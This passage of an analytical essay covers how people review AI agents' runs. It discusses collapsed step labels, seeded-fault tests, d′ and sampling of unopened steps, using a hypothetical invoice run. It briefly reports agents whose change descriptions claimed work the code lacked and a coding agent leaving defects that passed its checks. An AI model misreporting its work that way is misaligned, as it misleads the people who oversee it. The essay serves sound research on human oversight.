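The second row has 346 more marks than the first and reaches three more faults. Fewer than 1% of the newly marked steps are faulty, well below the break-even point of 2.1%, so each extra mark loses time on average. The last row assumes that reviewers keep opening every marked step, but they would soon ignore a mark that appears on everything and go back to choosing by position or by words like "error".

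### Rearranging the whole run

Some designers have replaced the list instead of improving its lines, as in several interfaces from 2025 and 2026 that show an agent's actions or a model's reasoning.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) presents an agent's work at several levels of detail, including a feed that separates reasoning from tool use and a timeline of how long each part took. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents a model's solutions to school math problems in three interactive forms: a diagram of linked values, a program the reader plays line by line, and text that appears one step at a time with matching colors for matching quantities. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li et al., 2025) shows a model's reasoning as a tree whose branches the user can edit, delete or collapse into a summary.

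| Study | People | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Finding stated facts in two runs each | 90 seconds per question instead of 145; 93% correct instead of 80% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 | Finding planted errors in solutions | 86% with the diagram, 83% with the program, 81% with stepped text, 74% with plain text |
| Pang and colleagues | 16 | People's own ratings | More sense of control, more awareness of assumptions and more confidence |

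The study by Zhou and colleagues is the only one of the three that measured whether people found faults, and its results are encouraging. People were also slightly faster with the diagram, taking 58 seconds per problem instead of 65. But the conditions were easier than in a real review. The solutions had only four to seven steps, and participants had good reason to expect an error because nine-tenths of the solutions in the collection they came from contained one. The stepped version also showed readers each step in turn, so they didn't have to judge from a label whether a step was worth seeing.

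Zhao and colleagues asked participants questions such as how long the agent had spent on part of its work, and told them where to look for the answers. Looking things up is part of reviewing, but the hard part for the accountant is knowing to ask about deleted rows. Part of the accuracy gain also came from one participant who scored only 50% with the older interface.

Ratings alone can't settle whether Pang's tree helps people catch mistakes, even though more awareness of assumptions seems to be what step 6 needs. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people who used the display of requirements and assumptions also became more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

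*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) shows an agent's plan as cards, each marked with the kind of action it involves, such as running code or changing a file. The user can edit, reorder or remove cards before the agent starts. This looks useful for choosing the action and object in a label, because the system supplies the kind of action regardless of the agent's wording. The system also highlights failed attempts in the record of a finished run. In the invoice run, this would draw attention to step 4, although step 7 is the one that needs it. The paper demonstrates the system on three tasks but doesn't test it with users.

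### Steps that start open

Some steps should start open regardless of their labels. If the agent had also paid the invoices, and a wrong payment took a full day to recover, the break-even chance of a fault would be about 0.3%. Few labels would give a reviewer enough reason to estimate the chance that low.

Even this comes too late for irreversible actions if the review happens after the run, so the agent has to stop and wait for confirmation before taking them. Zhuang and colleagues describe a system that holds each email until the user has seen the draft and confirmed it.

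Step 7 of the invoice run should start open because it failed a check, even though everything in the run could be undone from the original files. The summary can show the supplier, the amount and both invoice numbers for each of the five doubtful pairs, rather than all 43 rows or the code. For one pair, the accountant might see two bills for $1,240 from the same supplier, with number 5561 kept and number 5617 deleted. If that cut the time for a look from a minute to 15 seconds and raised the chance of spotting the fault from 80% to 95%, the break-even point would fall from 2.1% to about 0.4%.

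The best evidence that people use what starts open comes from *HANSEL*. Its researchers went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to trace the answer, about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run. The system tries to pick out the pages used in such steps and shows them beside the answer, with the agent's filters and searches still in place and the relevant parts highlighted in red.

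Fourteen people checked four answers this way and four with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. They used the open pages in all 56 trials, and in 54 of them turned to the pages immediately after reading the answer. Opening rates on websites are much lower, but these participants knew that a researcher was watching and had to submit a correct answer. On the tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds with the open pages and 168 with the ordinary display.

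Reviewers didn't clearly get better at catching mistakes. When the agent was wrong, they ended with the right answer in 19 of 28 trials, compared with 17 of 28 with the ordinary display, and the overall difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Some checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly. Opening a step in advance helps reviewers notice it, but they still have to examine it critically.

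The choice of what to open can also go wrong. The system missed 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence. Their definition of evidence is a bigger problem for the accountant, because it excluded steps that explored information the agent didn't use in its final answer. That exclusion is sensible for tracing where an answer came from, but the five missing invoices matter because the agent didn't use them. A summary that opens only the steps that support the answer would leave the invoices out, so the designer should also open steps that could show the answer is wrong.

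Each open step pushes the labels below it further down the screen. If all twelve started open, the accountant would be reading the raw record again. A reasonable limit is to open only irreversible steps and failed checks, showing just the details relevant to them.

### A judgment before approval

An accountant can look at five pairs of invoices without thinking about them. *Cognitive forcing* is meant to prevent this. Pang and colleagues describe it as an intervention at the moment of decision that disrupts quick habits of judgment and gets people to reason analytically. For example, a system might ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait for the AI's answer.

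Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before today's AI agents existed. The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses review screens by asking users what they like would therefore tend to reject the most effective ones.

Later systems have met the same resistance. An early version of the reasoning tree by Pang and colleagues stopped at every branch for the user to confirm the reasoning, which demanded too much attention. The finished version stops only where the model needs clarification, and lets the user skip the question. When stops stay frequent, users may refuse fewer dangerous commands, as the coding testers described earlier did as the requests piled up.

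Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, are more optimistic about involving people throughout. Their agent divides its spreadsheet work into actions that the user can inspect and change as they happen. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people detected errors that a review afterwards would not have revealed, and felt that the result was partly their own. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires taking part in decisions, and that better reviews after the fact won't provide it. That may be right for work that people want to do together with an agent, but taking part would defeat the purpose for the accountant, who handed over the reconciliation to do something else.

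A compromise is for the agent to stop a few times, at points chosen in advance. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should ask for confirmation during a multi-step task, and tests the model with people who monitor a simulated agent. Stopping more often can catch a mistake before it spoils later work, but it also uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. In the invoice run, the obvious place to stop is just after step 7, before the agent matches anything to the ledger.

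If the accountant is away, the question can wait until they come back and try to approve the run. Its wording then matters a good deal, because a reviewer can tick a box marked "I have reviewed step 7" without thinking, but has to look at the numbers to give a sensible answer to "Which of these five rows are separate invoices?" People in a hurry will still guess, much as Holstein's participants claimed to have solved images and then entered the AI's answer. But a wrong guess leaves a record, and anyone who has to choose between "duplicate" and "separate invoice" at least learns that some of the rows might be separate.

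Asking only about steps that fail a check would keep questions rare, but reviewers would learn that a run without a question has passed every check. They may then approve such runs even faster, although the checks cover only the faults somebody thought to list. Occasionally asking about a randomly chosen step would make a run without a question less reassuring, but it would also annoy reviewers, because these steps are nearly always fine.

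## Testing whether reviewers open the steps that matter

Suppose a company rewrites its labels, and the share of steps its reviewers open rises from 16% to 28%. If all the extra openings are of harmless steps like step 4, reviewers spend almost twice as long inside steps and catch no more faults. The overall rate can also stay low while reviews improve, because good labels let reviewers skip dull steps.

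Separate opening rates for steps with and without faults are more useful than a single combined rate. Good labels raise the opening rate for faulty steps without raising it for the others. In ordinary use nobody knows which steps are faulty, so a tester can place known faults, called *seeded faults*, in runs and see whether reviewers find them.

### Forty seeded faults

In a hypothetical test, ten accountants each review two twelve-step runs with vague labels and two with rewritten labels. The reviewers see 240 steps with each kind of label, of which 40 have a planted fault and 200 are clean.

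| | Vague labels | Rewritten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps opened | 8 of 40 (20%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Clean steps opened | 30 of 200 (15%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All steps opened | 38 of 240 (16%) | 50 of 240 (21%) |
| Faulty rate divided by clean rate | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| *d′* | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The overall rate rises by only five percentage points, although the accountants now open nearly four times as many faulty steps.

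Dividing the rate at which reviewers open faulty steps by the rate at which they open clean ones gives a likelihood ratio for opening. If 2% of steps are faulty in live use and reviewers open steps at the same rates as in the test, about 13% of the steps that the rewritten labels lead them to open would contain a fault, compared with under 3% for the vague labels. Using the times assumed earlier, those openings would save 607 minutes per 1,000 steps, compared with 41 for the vague labels.

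The ratio also changes when reviewers become more willing to open steps. *d′* (pronounced "d prime") comes from signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who look for bad AI outputs. In the model behind *d′*, each label arouses some suspicion, and the reviewer opens a step when the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from step to step, following one bell curve for clean steps and another of the same width for faulty ones. *d′* is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations.

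*d′* is the opening rate for faulty steps minus the rate for clean ones, after each rate is converted to its position on a standard bell curve. With the rewritten labels, 75% becomes 0.67 and 10% becomes −1.28, so *d′* is about 2.0. With the vague labels, it is −0.84 − (−1.04), or 0.2, so the accountants could hardly tell faulty steps from clean ones. If they lowered their threshold for opening steps with the rewritten labels, they might open 90% of the faulty steps and 25% of the clean ones. The ratio of the two rates would fall to 3.6, but *d′* would still be about 2.0.

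The formula fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, which often happens when a single reviewer sees only four faults. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, dealt with this by adding half a false alarm for anyone who had made none. With this correction, an accountant who opened none of 20 clean steps would count as having opened half of one, or 2.5%.

### Several measurements from each person

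The 40 faulty steps in each half of the test are not independent trials, because each accountant contributes four of them and may open every step or none. If the steps were independent, the 95% interval around the 75% rate would run from about 60% to 86%. But if the correlation between one person's openings is 0.5, the 40 steps give only as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 50% to 90%.

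Testing both kinds of label on the same accountants still has an advantage, because each person's results can be compared with their own. The tester calculates each accountant's change in opening rate between the two kinds of label and treats the ten changes as the data. Because people learn during a test, nobody should see the same run twice, and half the accountants should start with the rewritten labels.

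Reviewers can learn a lot from a little feedback. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect in code that had passed its automatic checks. They fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had done, 18 of 35 in the second. One participant had been confident about all three first-round solutions, found that one had failed, and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

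Results depend on the fault as well as the person. In that study, the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, although the researchers had not noticed such differences in a pilot. Showing 40 people the same fault would therefore reveal a lot about that fault but little about the labels in general.

### From the label to the verdict

A reviewer who opens the right step may still approve a bad run, because they also have to notice the evidence, judge that it shows a fault, and act on that judgment.

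| Link | How it can break in the invoice run | How to isolate the break |
|---|---|---|
| Label to opening | The accountant leaves step 7 closed | Record which steps each reviewer opens |
| Opening to noticing | The accountant scrolls past the five invoice numbers | Ask what was different about those rows, or track the reviewer's eyes |
| Noticing to judging | The accountant sees the different numbers and assumes that the supplier reissued the bills | Show the five pairs and ask which are duplicates |
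| Judging to verdict | The accountant believes that invoices are missing but approves the run | Compare the reviewer's stated findings with the verdict |

A click proves only that the details appeared on the screen. The reviewer can still miss an important one, as radiologists sometimes do. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a study in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of errors, the radiologists never looked directly at the nodule. In about 25%, they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognize it. In the remaining 45%, they looked for longer and still got it wrong. A record of which steps a reviewer opened is less detailed than eye tracking, since it doesn't show which line the reviewer looked at.

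General measures of eye movement don't fill that gap. Dissanayake and colleagues found that how many times per minute people's eyes came to rest did not reliably distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed. To find a break at the noticing link, a tester would need to know whether the reviewer looked at the five invoice numbers.

The programming study had no collapsed labels, but it gives the clearest count of where checking fails. In 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants did more than the required automatic check in 65. They examined a risk related to the task's requirements in 40, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, recognized the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. A measure of whether participants checked at all would therefore have given a score of 92%, although they fixed only 39% of the defects.

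The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. One agent had to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with canceled charges could miss this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, an accountant who opens step 7 and confirms that the agent deleted 43 rows hasn't checked whether those rows should have been deleted.

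Reviewers' confidence ratings can't replace these measurements. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect.

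A correct verdict doesn't prove that the reviewer opened the step that matters. An accountant could correctly reject the invoice run without opening anything, because the final result shows too few invoices or because they reject every run. A test should therefore include some runs without faults and ask for the reason behind each rejection. An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognized a problem with the AI's. Keeping their ratings may have been right, but the final ratings alone would not show whether the experts had noticed the problem.

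A tester can also find where reviewers fail by giving different groups different starting views of the same run. Suppose 30% of accountants reject the invoice run when step 7 starts closed, 35% when it starts open, and 85% when the summary shows the five pairs of invoice numbers. A better label that only got more accountants to open the step would then achieve little, because most of them would still miss the evidence in the details.

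### Finding answers and approving bad changes

The July 2026 test of AgentGUI by Zhao and colleagues starts after the opening link. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs in which an agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical exam questions. Each person reviewed one run of each kind, one in AgentGUI and the other in the agent's own dashboard. The researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions per run and rotated the runs and the order of the interfaces.

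People answered faster and more accurately with AgentGUI, saving an average of 55 seconds per question. Because each person was measured repeatedly, the researchers calculated each person's change and then how often a difference this large would appear if the direction of each change were random. It would appear 2.3% of the time for overall time, and 0.8% of the time for questions about how long parts of the run took. With eight people, the 0.8% result is possible only if all eight were faster.

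A version for collapsed summaries could keep the timing and scoring, remove the guidance on where to find the answers, and ask reviewers only whether the run's result is right.

In *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues propose a test in which reviewers would see real code changes written by agents, either alone, with the agent's full record, or with short extracts that cite the steps they came from. The main measure would be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. They also plan to measure comprehension, time, and whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy. They published the plan in November 2026, without results.

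They chose this measure because overall accuracy can hide bad approvals. If 90% of changes are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is 90% accurate despite approving every incorrect change. But a reviewer who rejects everything never approves a bad change, so the study should also report how often reviewers reject correct ones. If the extracts reduce bad approvals, a record of which citations reviewers opened would help explain why.

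### Guessing what is behind a label

Before recruiting accountants for a full test, a designer can show people a label on its own and ask what they think the agent did in that step. If nobody who reads "Cleaned up invoice data" mentions deleted rows, the label is weak, and the designer has found this out without seeding 40 faults. The designer can also show all twelve labels, ask "Which step would you open to find out whether an invoice went missing?", and compare the choices with the record. Both questions prompt people to think about something a real reviewer may not consider, so a label that passes doesn't guarantee that anyone will open the step.

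A language model can answer the same questions in seconds, but it may not choose as people do. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) compared a model's choices with those of 3,431 people in 12 tests of where users click first on an image of a website, app or diagram. The model's most common choice matched the people's in 71% of the 45 tasks. But the overall pattern of choices differed significantly in 53% of the tasks, and the lack of a significant difference in the rest doesn't prove that the patterns matched.

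The model usually gave nearly all its clicks to one item related in meaning to the task. People chose an average of nine different items per task, while the model chose about five. Some people's clicks showed that they had misunderstood a label. The model mostly failed to reproduce these mistakes, which are the ones a designer needs to find. When the researchers asked the model to play one person at a time, instead of predicting a whole group, its pattern of clicks differed from the real one in 96% of tasks.

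Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 did no better at predicting clicks, and the researchers did not test the stronger models released since. They also work for a company that sells tests with real users. The people in their tests looked at pictures of screens, where layout matters more than in a list of labels.

A model is therefore more useful for rejecting labels than for approving them. If it can't guess that "Cleaned up invoice data" involved deleting rows, an accountant probably can't either. But a model would understand "Deduped df on composite key", so its success with a label is weak evidence that an accountant would understand that label.

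### Realistic faults, at a realistic rate

The easiest faults to plant may differ from the ones agents produce. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tests AI systems on 100 errors planted in research papers, acknowledges this problem and suggests weighting each kind of error by how common it is in real papers. Suppose reviewers open 90% of steps with a wrong exchange rate and 30% of steps with a dropped invoice. A test with equal numbers of each gives an opening rate of 60%. If dropped invoices are four times as common in real runs, the weighted rate is 42%. The AI systems in the 2026 paper had particular trouble with omissions, and the five missing invoices are errors of this kind.

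Real failures are a good source of faults to plant. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 code changes by agents. When a description did not match its code, the most common problem was that it claimed work the code did not contain. After planting a fault in step 7 of the invoice run, the tester should rerun the later steps. Otherwise, step 8 might still list all 212 invoices, and reviewers could find the fault from a contradiction that no real run would contain.

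The supposedly clean steps also need checking. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed runs that an automatic scorer had marked as failures. In each of four setups, the scorer had wrongly failed between 9 and 14 of 165 runs, often because it rejected a correct answer for its format. Gan and colleagues also marked the first consequential error in each failed run, which is a useful rule for deciding which step counts as faulty. In the invoice run this is step 7, but a reviewer might reasonably find the fault from the row count in step 9. The tester should decide before the test whether opening step 9 also counts.

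Seeding many faults changes how people search. In the invented test, one step in six is faulty, instead of the one in 50 assumed for live use. Chen and Howe studied a similar change using simple images as a stand-in for mammograms. They added images with targets, raising the share that contained one from 4% to 44%, and told participants they had done so. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms, while *d′* stayed about the same. In the other experiment, the average time before answering "absent" rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. The low-prevalence effect predicts this pattern, although the conditions also differed in how second readers checked the answers.

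What the tester tells reviewers can have a similar effect. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with nine figures to check. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when told the true rate. This was one AI model following explicit costs, so people may react less sharply. Still, an invitation that mentions planted errors will probably make reviewers more careful than they usually are.

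A test with many faults can therefore show that one set of labels is better than another under the same conditions, but its 75% opening rate is probably higher than the rate in live use. Collecting 40 faults when 2% of steps are faulty would take 2,000 steps, or about 167 runs, for each kind of label. A company could instead add a few seeded runs to its reviewers' normal work over several months, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. It would have to remove those runs before anyone paid a supplier based on one.

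### Opening closed steps at random

To find out about the faults that agents actually produce, a company can have someone examine a random sample of the steps left closed in finished reviews. Lawyers do something similar after using software to search large collections of documents. They sample the unread documents to estimate *elusion*, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

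Suppose checkers open 150 closed steps and find no faults. If 2% of closed steps had a fault, and checkers always spotted it, the chance of 150 clean results would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is therefore about 2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a complication estimate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases, if there are more than 30.

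If the checkers spot only 80% of faults, the bound rises to 2% / 0.8, or 2.5%. That is slightly above the earlier example's break-even point of 2.1%, so 150 clean checks don't quite establish that the closed steps were not worth opening, but about 180 would. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* makes a similar allowance for swabs that miss infections in a COVID-19 survey in England. It assumes that a test detects 65% of infections, so 476 negative results in an area would rule out a rate above 1.2%.

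Over twelve closed steps, a bound of 2.5% still allows about a quarter of runs to contain a fault, if faults are independent.

The bound depends on how the company draws the sample and who checks it. If faults cluster in certain runs, 150 steps from 150 different runs provide more information than every step from a dozen runs. A new version of the agent makes old checks less relevant. The checkers also shouldn't know what the first reviewer did. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that when people who assess a sample of documents can guess the earlier decisions, there is no limit to how wrong the estimate could be. A company can avoid this by mixing steps the reviewer opened with steps the reviewer left closed. It can also seed a few faults to find out whether its checkers really spot 80% of them.

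Adjusting the labels and sampling again until a sample comes back clean makes it more likely that testing stops on a sample that looks too good by chance. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same problem in legal work. If the true fault rate stayed at 2.5%, one sample of 150 would have about a 5% chance of coming back clean, but ten such samples would have about a 40% chance of including at least one clean one.

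When the checks do find faults, the company can estimate what share of faulty steps reviewers open without seeding any. Suppose reviewers opened 600 of 5,000 steps last month and found 60 faults. Checkers then examine 220 of the 4,400 closed steps, or one in 20, and find two faults. This suggests that the closed steps contain 40 detectable faults. If reviewers and checkers both spot 80% of the faults in the steps they examine, there were about 75 faults in the opened steps and 50 in the closed ones, so reviewers opened 60% of the faulty steps. But with only two faults in the sample, the true figure could be from about 30% to over 90%. The company would need to check many more closed steps before it could tell whether new labels had helped.
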